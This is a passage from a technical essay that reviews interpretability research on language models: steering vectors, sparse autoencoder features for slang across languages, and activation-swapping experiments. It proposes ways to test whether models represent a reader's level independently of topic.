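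The more serious problem is that the hobbyist steered at the last layer. Leaving out a final rescaling step, all the model does after that layer is multiply its activation vector h by a fixed matrix W to score each word in its vocabulary:

scores after steering = W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv

The added term, αWv, doesn't depend on the prompt, so it gives each word the same bonus or penalty whether the model is explaining the sun or contract law. An experimenter could get the same result without looking inside the model, by compiling a list of words to favour and avoid.

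Changing word probabilities can effectively control readability. *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation* (2026) describes a system that predicts how readers' eyes would move over each candidate word and adjusts the word's probability accordingly. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) also changes probabilities, to strengthen the influence of an instruction that describes a persona. Neither method needs the model to have a reusable internal variable for discourse level.

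When a steering vector is added at an earlier layer, the remaining layers can turn it into different words for different subjects. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026), which studies vectors that improve reasoning, reports that directions at high layers are tied more directly to particular words, while those at lower and middle layers have more diffuse associations. Braun and colleagues steered at middle-to-late layers, so it is harder to dismiss their results as the effect of making a fixed set of words more likely.

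The hobbyist also found that asking Qwen for a particular school grade hardly worked, since the answers scored between about 6 and 9 whatever the request. This doesn't seem typical. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compares prompting with steering on personality, sentiment and language features, and finds that prompting does better overall. Steering was competitive for the coarsest instructions but fell further behind as they became more specific. If that also holds for level, steering may separate "child" from "specialist" but be worse at separating "graduate student" from "senior researcher".

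### Slang in nine languages

Averaging two sets of texts gives one direction, which may mix several properties. Sparse autoencoders, which the Python project used to examine its expert direction, can help to pull such mixtures apart. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) gives the standard formulas:

z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

The first step turns the activation h into a much longer list z, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second step reconstructs an approximation of h from z. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps most entries of z at zero. Each entry of z is called a feature, and the matching column of W_d is that feature's direction in the activations. An experimenter can see which texts activate a feature, then steer the model by adding that feature's direction to its activations.

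Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, used this method to ask whether a model represents informal language the same way across languages. They collected 10,653 sentences in English, Hebrew and Russian. Every sentence contained a word with both a literal and a slang sense, such as "fire" in "there was a big fire in London" and "That movie was straight fire", so slang couldn't be identified from the word alone. The English sentences covered 130 such words, but the Hebrew ones only 18 and the Russian ones 15.

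The researchers ran the sentences through Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google model, and used existing autoencoders with 131,072 features at layers 9 and 20. For each feature, they calculated

difference = (share of slang uses that activate it) − (share of literal uses that activate it)

Feature 35440 at layer 20, for example, was active for 59.9 percent of English slang uses and 7.8 percent of literal ones. The figures were 24.0 and 2.8 percent in Hebrew, and 28.7 and 1.3 percent in Russian. The researchers listed the 100 features with the largest differences in each language and defined the shared core as the features on all three lists. Most features on each list were specific to one language.

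The researchers steered Gemma by averaging the directions of the core features, scaling the result to length 1 and adding it at every token Gemma wrote. The steering strength ranged from −150 (towards formal language) to 100 (towards informal language). Gemma completed 20 openings, such as "The coffee from that shop tastes", in nine languages, and GPT-4o-mini rated the formality of each completion from 0 to 1. These ratings correlated at 0.62 with human ratings of 120 completions in four of the languages.

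The table shows the correlation between steering strength and formality at layer 20. A value of −1 would mean that formality fell in a straight line as strength increased.

| Language | Used to find the features | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | −0.703 |
| Hebrew | Yes | −0.737 |
| Russian | Yes | −0.732 |
| German | No | −0.689 |
| Japanese | No | −0.753 |
| Hindi | No | −0.546 |
| Thai | No | −0.592 |
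| Georgian | No | −0.353 |
| Amharic | No | −0.368 |

Across the six new languages, average formality fell from 0.628 at one end of the range to 0.231 at the other. More than 92 percent of the completions stayed in the right language, and the rest switched to English. Five vectors made from random features gave average correlations of 0.018 in English and 0.002 in German, so a general disturbance doesn't explain the result.

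The impressive transfer may not be specific to the shared core. The researchers also steered each of the three original languages with features that ranked in the top 20 for the other two but not for that language. The correlations were −0.724 for English, −0.768 for Hebrew and −0.770 for Russian, all slightly stronger than with the core. The core features also point in fairly different directions. Their average cosine similarity at layer 20 is 0.126, which is well above that of random features but corresponds to an angle of about 83 degrees. Gemma seems to represent informality with a loose group of features, many of which work in more than one language, rather than with a single variable.

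### Nine features or twenty

The paper is inconsistent about the size of the core. The main text gives nine features at each layer, and an appendix lists them. But the main text also reports a test in which the researchers shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, and there the overlap before shuffling is 20 features. The random-feature experiment also used sets of 20, supposedly to match the size of the core.

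The list of nine for layer 20 cannot be right. Feature 93521 is among the top ten in all three languages, so it should be in the core, but it is missing from the list. The first feature on the list has a reported average difference of 42.6 percentage points, but the largest differences for any feature in English, Hebrew and Russian are 52.1, 22.0 and 42.0 points, so no feature could average more than 38.7. The list for layer 9 has no such conflicts.

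The overlap probably still exceeds chance, because the shuffled labels never produced more than seven shared features. The steering results don't depend on the count either. But a reader can't tell which features went into the layer 20 vector, which makes it harder to know what the vector represents.

### Informality or enthusiasm

Using the same word in both senses controls for vocabulary but not for meaning. "Fire" and "sick" both mean "excellent" as slang, and the Hebrew and Russian examples include words for "fire" and "gun" that also express approval. A feature that distinguishes the two senses might therefore respond to praise instead of informality.

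The researchers checked which words each feature's direction makes more likely, and the results are mixed on whether the features represent informality or praise. Feature 35440 promotes "dudes", "guys" and "homie", which are informal but not praise. Feature 88782, which is among the top ten in English and Russian, promotes "awesome", "amazing", "terrific" and "gorgeous", all words of praise, most of which are acceptable in formal writing.

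Transfer to Thai or Georgian shows that the vector isn't tied to the slang words used to find it. Kialy and colleagues also found that the steered completions contain slang that exists only in the target language, which is evidence that the vector represents informality. But it could instead represent enthusiasm, which should transfer too because people express it in every language. This is hard to rule out because most of the openings lead into an opinion of a film, a meal or a party, and a gushing completion would probably get a low formality score.

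A better test would steer a definition of rain, which offers nothing to praise, and measure sentiment along with formality. The researchers could also look for the features in pairs such as "children" and "kids", which differ in register but hardly in meaning, or check whether slang insults activate them as strongly as slang compliments do.

Even a clean result would be about formality rather than discourse level, because none of the 20 openings calls for technical knowledge. The study is more useful as a model for an experiment on level that uses different subject areas instead of different languages. The experimenter would look for features that separate definitions for children from definitions for specialists in three subject areas, then steer with the features common to all three in six other areas.

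### When steering for something else changes the register

In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) steered three models for behaviours unrelated to style and checked whether the style changed anyway. One vector made the models more likely to choose a million dollars today over a billion in a year. Others concerned the use of force or the risks of AI.

Another language model scored the steered and unsteered answers from 0 to 2 on 15 dimensions, including formality, use of terminology and depth of reasoning. The researchers kept only dimensions on which the scoring model's judgments agreed at least moderately with a person's. They tested each combination of three models, 11 behaviours and 15 dimensions, and 424 of the 495 tests showed a statistically significant shift.

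The shifts were less orderly than the number of significant results suggests. Formality fell significantly in 46 percent of its tests but rose in 30 percent, and the use of terminology rose or fell depending on the model and behaviour. The most consistent changes were increases in ambiguity and contradictions, found in 94 and 91 percent of tests respectively. These look more like signs of a disturbed model than of a change in register. The main comparison was between steered and unsteered answers, so it can't show how much a random vector of the same length would have changed the answers.

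Some of the shifts in register could also have happened because the model's message changed, even if it represents register and message separately. People tend to argue for taking the million dollars in a different style from the one they use to argue for patience, so a model that changes its argument could change its style too.

Adarsh and colleagues compared the behaviour vectors directly with the style vectors and found almost no similarity at the middle layers but more at later ones. They suggest that this growing overlap partly explains the side effects. However, two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would also show almost no similarity. They also averaged the similarities over the style dimensions, so positive and negative values could have cancelled out.

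They then tried to undo the shifts with a second vector. For formality, this vector was the average activation of unsteered answers that scored 2 minus the average for those that scored 0. They added or subtracted it while still steering for the behaviour, and did the same for five other dimensions. This restored the original score in 78 percent of 11,833 cases. In about 93 percent of the successful cases, the model preferred the same option as before the correction.

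The 78 percent figure is generous. The researchers selected answers whose score had jumped from one extreme to the other, tried increasing strengths until one worked, and used the best of three versions of the method for each combination of model, dimension and direction. After that many attempts, some scores would probably have returned to normal by chance. The preferred option also stayed the same much less often in one case, at 61 percent when the researchers added formality to Qwen's answers.

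Still, one vector for terminology corrected 86 percent of its cases, across questions on subjects as different as utilitarianism and wallpaper settings. This suggests that the models have directions for aspects of register that work with many kinds of content. But the vectors came from answers to the same sets of questions, so the experiment doesn't show that they would work on a new subject.

Removing a quality was often easier than adding it. In Gemma, subtracting the terminology vector worked in 94 percent of cases, but adding it worked in only 56 percent. For reasoning depth, the figures across all three models were 96 and 63 percent. A model can simplify an answer by leaving things out, but making one more technical requires adding technical content. A level vector might therefore turn a definition of escrow written for a specialist into one for a child more reliably than the reverse,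 even if the model has a shared representation of level.

Braun and colleagues found much less spillover when they steered summaries. Steering for one property generally did not change the others they measured, except that toxic summaries were also more negative. However, they measured only four properties, and an article constrains a summary far more than a question about a million dollars constrains an answer. A definition is probably constrained less than a summary but more than such an answer, because the term fixes the subject but the model can choose the facts.

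## Swapping the audience between two definitions

An interchange intervention copies activations from one run of a model into another. Unlike steering, it doesn't require choosing how much to change the activations, and the changes that work in steering are often far larger than the differences between natural runs. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which gives a formal theory of the method, describes a model processing a "base" input while some of its internal values come from a "source" input. No published study seems to have swapped the audience of a definition this way, but researchers have swapped languages, questions and simple word tasks.

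### One swap, step by step

The experiment needs two prompts with different subjects and different readers:

1. Run "Define tulip for a five-year-old" and save the residual stream vector at the prompt's last token after every layer.
2. Run "Define rain for a scientist". After a chosen layer, replace the vector at the last token with the one saved from the same layer of the tulip run.
3. Let the model finish its computation and write a definition.
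4. Repeat this for each layer.

A definition of rain written for a child would be a combination found in neither prompt, since the tulip prompt doesn't mention rain and the rain prompt doesn't mention a child.

| Hypothesis | Predicted result | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared level representation | A child's definition of rain | "Rain is water that falls from the clouds and makes puddles." |
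| Topic-bound routines | No coherent change | "Rain is liquid precipitation formed by condensation." |
| Stored definitions | Traces of tulips | "Rain is a pretty thing that comes in lots of colors." |

If the model uses topic-bound routines, the copied vector sets up a routine for simplifying definitions of flowers, which doesn't help simplify a definition of rain. If the model relies on stored definitions, the vector helps it retrieve a remembered text about tulips, and some of that text may appear in the definition of rain.

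The predictions are less clear-cut than they appear in the table. Even in a model with a shared representation of level, the whole vector probably contains some information about tulips, so traces of tulips could just mean that the experimenter copied too much. A child's definition of rain is also ambiguous evidence, since the step that identifies the reader might be the only one common to all subjects.

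Judges could rate each definition's subject and level separately, without knowing how it was produced. The natural standard is the same model's ordinary definition of rain for a five-year-old. That definition would probably contain different facts as well as shorter words, so a swap that only replaced "precipitation" with "water" would be a partial success.

### Swapping languages instead of readers

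Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) ran the closest finished experiment in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. They gave Llama 2 7B prompts with five example translations followed by a word to translate. In a typical pair, the source prompt was for translating "book" from German into Italian, and the target prompt was for translating "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the last token's vector from the source prompt to the target prompt, one layer at a time, for 200 pairs.

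| Layer of the copy | Word the model favoured | Equivalent for definitions |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese | Scientist's definition of rain |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian | Child's definition of rain |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian | Child's definition of tulip |

The middle row shows what a successful audience swap would look like. The last token's representation apparently encodes the output language a few layers before it encodes the word, and copying that representation at a layer in between can change the language without changing the word.

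Definitions might not follow the same order, since Dumas and colleagues mention a study of factual recall in which it was reversed. If a model settled the subject before the reader, the swap would produce a *scientist's* definition of *tulip* partway through, which would be equally good evidence that the model can represent subject and reader separately. If the model settled both at the same time, neither mixed combination would appear at the last token, even if the model represented them separately.

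The translation study shows how a missing combination can mislead. Copying vectors at the last token never produced "book" in Chinese. But when the researchers copied the vectors at the word to be translated, starting at any layer from 0 to 15 and continuing through all later layers, "book" in Chinese became the favoured answer.

This still left open whether the model has one concept of a book or a separate German one, French one and so on. To find out, they averaged the vectors for the same word across five source prompts with different languages. If each vector is the sum of a concept and a language, then

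average vector = concept + average of the language parts

and the concept survives. If concept and language are entangled, the average should be a muddle that the model struggles to translate. In fact, the model translated the averaged vector better than a vector from a single prompt. Averaging over prompts with the same pair of languages brought no such improvement.

This is good evidence for a shared concept, although five entangled vectors could also have enough in common for their average to resemble "book" more than any other word. The same test would suit discourse level. An experimenter could average the last-token vectors from requests to define tulip, car, wind and escrow for a five-year-old, then copy the average into the request to define rain for a scientist. A shared level representation should survive the averaging while the four subjects blur. (This is the additive model again,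 applied to a model as it writes.)

Dumas and colleagues replaced the vectors at a word in a dictionary-style prompt with averaged vectors for another concept. The model then defined that other concept about as well as when asked for it directly, or slightly better, so transplanted vectors can control a whole definition. But the transplant changed what the definition was about, and the researchers scored how close its meaning was to reference definitions, which doesn't measure whether it suits its reader.

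### Where to copy

Copying the audience at the words that name it proves very little. Replacing the vectors for "scientist" with those for "five-year-old" before the first layer amounts to editing the prompt. Copying every position of a later layer has the same problem, because Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, for prompts of equal length, this changes the output exactly as much as replacing the whole prompt. In either case, a child's definition would show only that the model follows instructions.

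The copy should therefore come from a later position, where the model has already used the words that name the reader. The end of the prompt is a good candidate. According to *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), vectors that can carry a task into a new prompt tend to work only at key tokens, such as the colon just before the answer. Ending both prompts with "Definition:" would provide such a token. It would also avoid the need to align "five-year-old" with "scientist", which may have different numbers of tokens.

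But copying at one late position leaves the word "scientist" in the prompt, so the model may read the audience from that word again and not use the copied activation. In experiments by Shih and colleagues, copying the right activation at one layer had almost no effect.

*Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) reports another null result, on two-step problems. In one example, the target run had an intermediate value of 2 and then had to add 3, while the source run had an intermediate value of 12 and a final answer of 11. Successfully copying the source's intermediate value into the target run should have produced 12 + 3 = 15, an answer neither run would give on its own. The predicted answer never appeared across 16 pairs of problems, eight layers and three positions. The model may have had no reusable intermediate value, or it may have kept the value somewhere else or recomputed it from the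 prompt. A failed audience swap would be open to similar explanations.

The model doesn't always reread its instructions, though. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) used prompts that combine a text with a question, such as a story about Bob in Paris and a question about the character's name. They copied the last token's vector at a middle layer from a prompt with a question about the city. The model then answered "Paris", although the question in its own prompt was still about the name. Across 18 models and 15 datasets, the correct answer to the transplanted question kept at least 70 percent of its normal probability in 98 of 106 combinations of model and task.

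This is an encouraging precedent, because their question corresponds to the audience and their story to the subject. But their tasks were much easier to score, because every question had to make sense for every story and have its own one-word answer. Some terms have no proper definition for a five-year-old, and the definitions for a child and a scientist may both begin "Rain is", so the next token may not distinguish the two audiences.

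The experimenter can prevent rereading by blocking the later tokens from attending to the words that name the reader, much as Christensen and colleagues blocked access to the description of a program. Blocking alone will probably change the definition, so the experimenter also needs a run with blocking but no copied vector. If that run gives a generic definition and adding the copied vector turns it into a definition for a child, the vector must have supplied the level.

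### When the first few words do the work

A successful swap can also mislead, because a childish opening could keep the rest of the definition childish even if the copied vector had no further effect.

Zhu and Zhu (2026) ran into this problem in *One Token Can Be Enough* when they compared prompting with steering in four models on five tasks, including politeness, sentiment and the refusal of harmful requests. Steering only at the prompt's last token, or for five tokens, often kept much of the effect of steering throughout and did less damage to the model's general abilities. In one example, the model wrote "Sorry" after a single steered token and went on to refuse without further steering. Zhu and Zhu say they can't tell from their experiments whether brief steering changes a lasting internal state or whether the generated words carry the effect forward.

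They also prove that changing the vector of one existing token can, under certain conditions, affect one part of the attention mechanism exactly as adding a word to the prompt would. A copied vector could therefore plausibly stand in for "for a five-year-old". But the proof holds everything else in the model fixed, and longer prompts made the match harder to maintain. Politeness is also closer to formality than to discourse level.

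Two extra runs would help to separate the explanations for definitions:

- **Fixed opening:** After the swap, the experimenter makes the definition begin "Rain is a form of liquid precipitation that" and lets the model continue. If the rest is still childish, the copied vector is doing more than choosing the first words.
- **Borrowed opening:** The experimenter gives an ordinary run for a scientist the first few words of the swapped definition. If the rest is just as childish as in the swapped definition, those words may be enough to explain the result.

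### Searching for the smallest sufficient part

The vector from the tulip run carries information about tulips as well as about the reader. To copy only the level, an experimenter can replace part of the vector:

new vector = rain vector + PPᵀ(tulip vector − rain vector)

The columns of P are k orthogonal unit vectors. Multiplying the difference by PPᵀ keeps only its components along them. With k = 1, the experimenter copies a single coordinate, and with k equal to the vector's dimension, the experimenter copies the whole vector.

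*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, a way to learn the directions. The method carries out many swaps and adjusts P until the model gives the output it should give if only the chosen variable had changed. Here the target would be the model's own definition of rain for a five-year-old. The usual score is the share of new swaps that produce the expected output. *RAVEL* (2024) uses the method in a benchmark for changing one attribute of an entity while leaving the others alone, which is very similar to changing the level but not the subject. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the number of directions as well, so the experimenter doesn't have to search for the smallest sufficient k by hand.

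If a few directions learned from definitions of plants and weather also turned a definition of escrow written for a lawyer into one written for a child, that would be strong evidence that the model represents level the same way across topics. But the search is powerful enough to find directions that produce this change without representing level.

Suppose two numbers in the vector matter:

| | First number | Second number |
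|---|---|---|
| Scientist's run | 0 | 0 |
| Child's run | 1 | 0 |
| Effect on the definition's level | None | Large |

Copying both numbers from the child's run gives (1, 0), and the definition doesn't change because the second number is still 0. But copying only along the diagonal gives (0.5, 0.5). This changes the second number, so the definition becomes simpler, even though the model never uses that number to tell children from scientists.

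*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls this an interpretability illusion and proposes a test. The experimenter removes the part of the direction that can't affect the output, then repeats the copy with what remains. In the example, only the second axis remains, and since the two runs have the same value there, the copy has no effect. If the copy still worked about as well, that would be evidence against the illusion.

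Tanyel and Ayvaz trained single directions on 78 language tasks in six small models. At 16,489 of 18,221 places in the models, copying along the learned direction changed the output significantly more than copying the whole vector. At 4,300 places, the learned direction had an effect but copying the whole vector had no significant positive effect, even in the most favourable context they tried. Most of these effects were small.

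Much of the excess came from the training objective, which kept rewarding larger changes in the output. At the last layer, directions trained with the usual objective had a typical effect 1.6 to 3 times that of replacing the whole prompt, depending on the model. When the researchers instead trained the directions to match the effect of replacing the prompt, the median result was within 3 percent of it. They recommend using the whole-vector copy as the reference for any learned part.

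This advice needs adapting for definitions. Copying the whole vector from the tulip run may carry over information about tulips, so copying only part of it could legitimately work better for producing a child's definition of rain. A fairer comparison is to copy the whole vector from "Define rain for a five-year-old", which differs from the target prompt only in its reader. A direction is suspect if it simplifies the definition more than this copy does at the same place.

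A partly copied vector also combines values from two runs, so it may not resemble anything the model normally computes. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines this problem.

### The controls

The main swap uses familiar subjects and prompts that name the reader explicitly. The table lists some harder cases, which should use directions learned from other prompts.

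| Control | Copy from | Copy into | Expected if the copy carries level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out subject | Tulip, five-year-old | Escrow, lawyer | Simple definition of escrow |
| Invented word | Tulip, five-year-old | Made-up burrowing animal, zoologist | Simple definition of the animal |
| Implied reader | "My daughter starts kindergarten on Monday. She wants to know what a tulip is." | Rain, scientist | Simple definition of rain |
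| Conflicting style | "hey whats a tulip?? its for my botany professor" | Rain, five-year-old | Technical definition of rain |
| Same reader | Tulip, scientist | Rain, scientist | No change in level |

The animal is invented so that the model can't rely on a stored definition, and "escrow" tests whether the directions work outside the subjects used to find them. People who want technical answers often ask for them in technical language, so the conflicting style helps separate the style of the request from the level of the answer. If copying the vector from the message about the botany professor made the definition of rain chatty, the vector would represent the style of the request instead of the level of the answer.

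Implying the reader instead of naming one is a useful control because a vector taken after "five-year-old" might carry little more than that phrase. Even if this control failed, the model could still have a shared representation of level. Davidson and Gureckis (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared prompts that state a task as an instruction with prompts that show the same task through examples, and found that the two relied on different, partly overlapping parts of the model. Hints about a child are not quite the same as examples, but a model could also process them by a different route from an explicit mention of the child.

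*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) offers a good template for a stricter test. It copies the last token's vector from a prompt that states a constraint into one that doesn't. The copy counts as a success only if it shifts the model's preference between two answers by more than a preset amount when the constraint applies, and by no more than that amount when it doesn't. The experiment also includes shuffled sources. An audience experiment could similarly require that the vector from a prompt written for a child simplify the definition of rain but not change the answer to "What is 17 × 3?", which is the same for everyone.

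An experimenter could use readers at several levels to test whether the copied state is more than a label for "child" or "expert". Panigrahi and August took one of their sets of five readers, from child to expert, from a WIRED video series. The experimenter could ask the model to define a tulip for each of the five, then copy the vector from each run into the same request about rain. If the five definitions of rain also ran in order from child to expert, that would suggest a scale. Each version would come from a separate run, unlike in Panigrahi and August's test.

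### Tasks and languages that models can recombine

The idea of moving an instruction as a vector comes from experiments on simple word tasks. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave models prompts with several examples of a task, such as words followed by their opposites. Each attention layer contains several heads, which gather information separately. The researchers averaged each head's output at the last token across these prompts, then inserted the averages, one head at a time, into prompts with shuffled answers to see which heads restored the right answer.

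In GPT-J, an early open model, researchers selected ten attention heads and summed their average outputs to get a "function vector" for each task. Adding this vector to a prompt with no examples raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 percent in GPT-J, and from 8.2 to 83.8 percent in the largest Llama 2 model. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. After the words "The word 'x' means", with a real word in place of x, GPT-J gave the opposite 55 percent of the time with the vector and 1.5 percent without it.

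Todd and colleagues also tried to build new tasks by arithmetic. For example, to get the capital of the last country in a list, they calculated

last capital = last country + first capital − first country

The result was right 60 percent of the time, better than both a vector extracted directly for that task (15 percent) and a prompt with ten examples (32 percent). But the same recipe managed only 6 percent for translating the last word into French and 7 percent for giving its opposite. The equivalent for discourse level would be

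rain for a child = rain for a scientist + tulip for a child − tulip for a scientist

The mixed results suggest that such sums may work for some subjects and fail for others. The analogy is also loose because each of these tasks has a one-word answer, while a definition requires dozens of choices. "Define for a child" might even be a single task whose vector has no separate part for discourse level.

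Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, worked with longer answers. They made steering vectors from requests with and without an added instruction, such as "Format the output as JSON". Steering with these vectors on new requests that lacked the instruction raised the four models' compliance from about 10 to about 30 percent. The phrase "for a five-year-old" can be added to a request in the same way, so their method would be easy to apply to a change of reader. However, their instructions mostly concerned the form of the answer, and a change of reader also affects which facts belong in it.

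The clearest case of separate parts comes from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. In March 2025, its Transformer Circuits Thread published an analysis of how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a request for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The researchers broke the computation down into features, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and found that 20 of the 27 features in the multilingual part were active for all three prompts. They then changed one component at a time:

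- **Operation:** Replacing the features for opposites with features for synonyms made the model give a synonym of "small".
- **Word:** Replacing the features for "small" with features for "hot" made it give the opposite of "hot".
- **Language:** Replacing the features that identify the language changed the language of the answer.

The replacement features for the operation and the word came from English prompts but worked in all three languages. If language corresponds to audience and "small" to the subject, a shared representation of level predicts these results. Still, the synonym features had to be raised to six times their natural strength for the operation swap, which only began to work at about four times. The method also couldn't trace how some features change where the model attends, which happened at a crucial step in this task.

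Language is probably easier to separate from content than level is. A correct translation keeps the meaning, and a word usually belongs to one language, whereas simplifying a definition usually changes its content and can be done to any degree. English still acted as a default, with the shared features connected more strongly to English words than to French or Chinese ones. Models may have a default level too, as GPT-4's drift towards high-school explanations in the *ELI-WHY* study suggests. If so, a swap towards the default could succeed more easily than one away from it, so the experimenter should copy in both directions.
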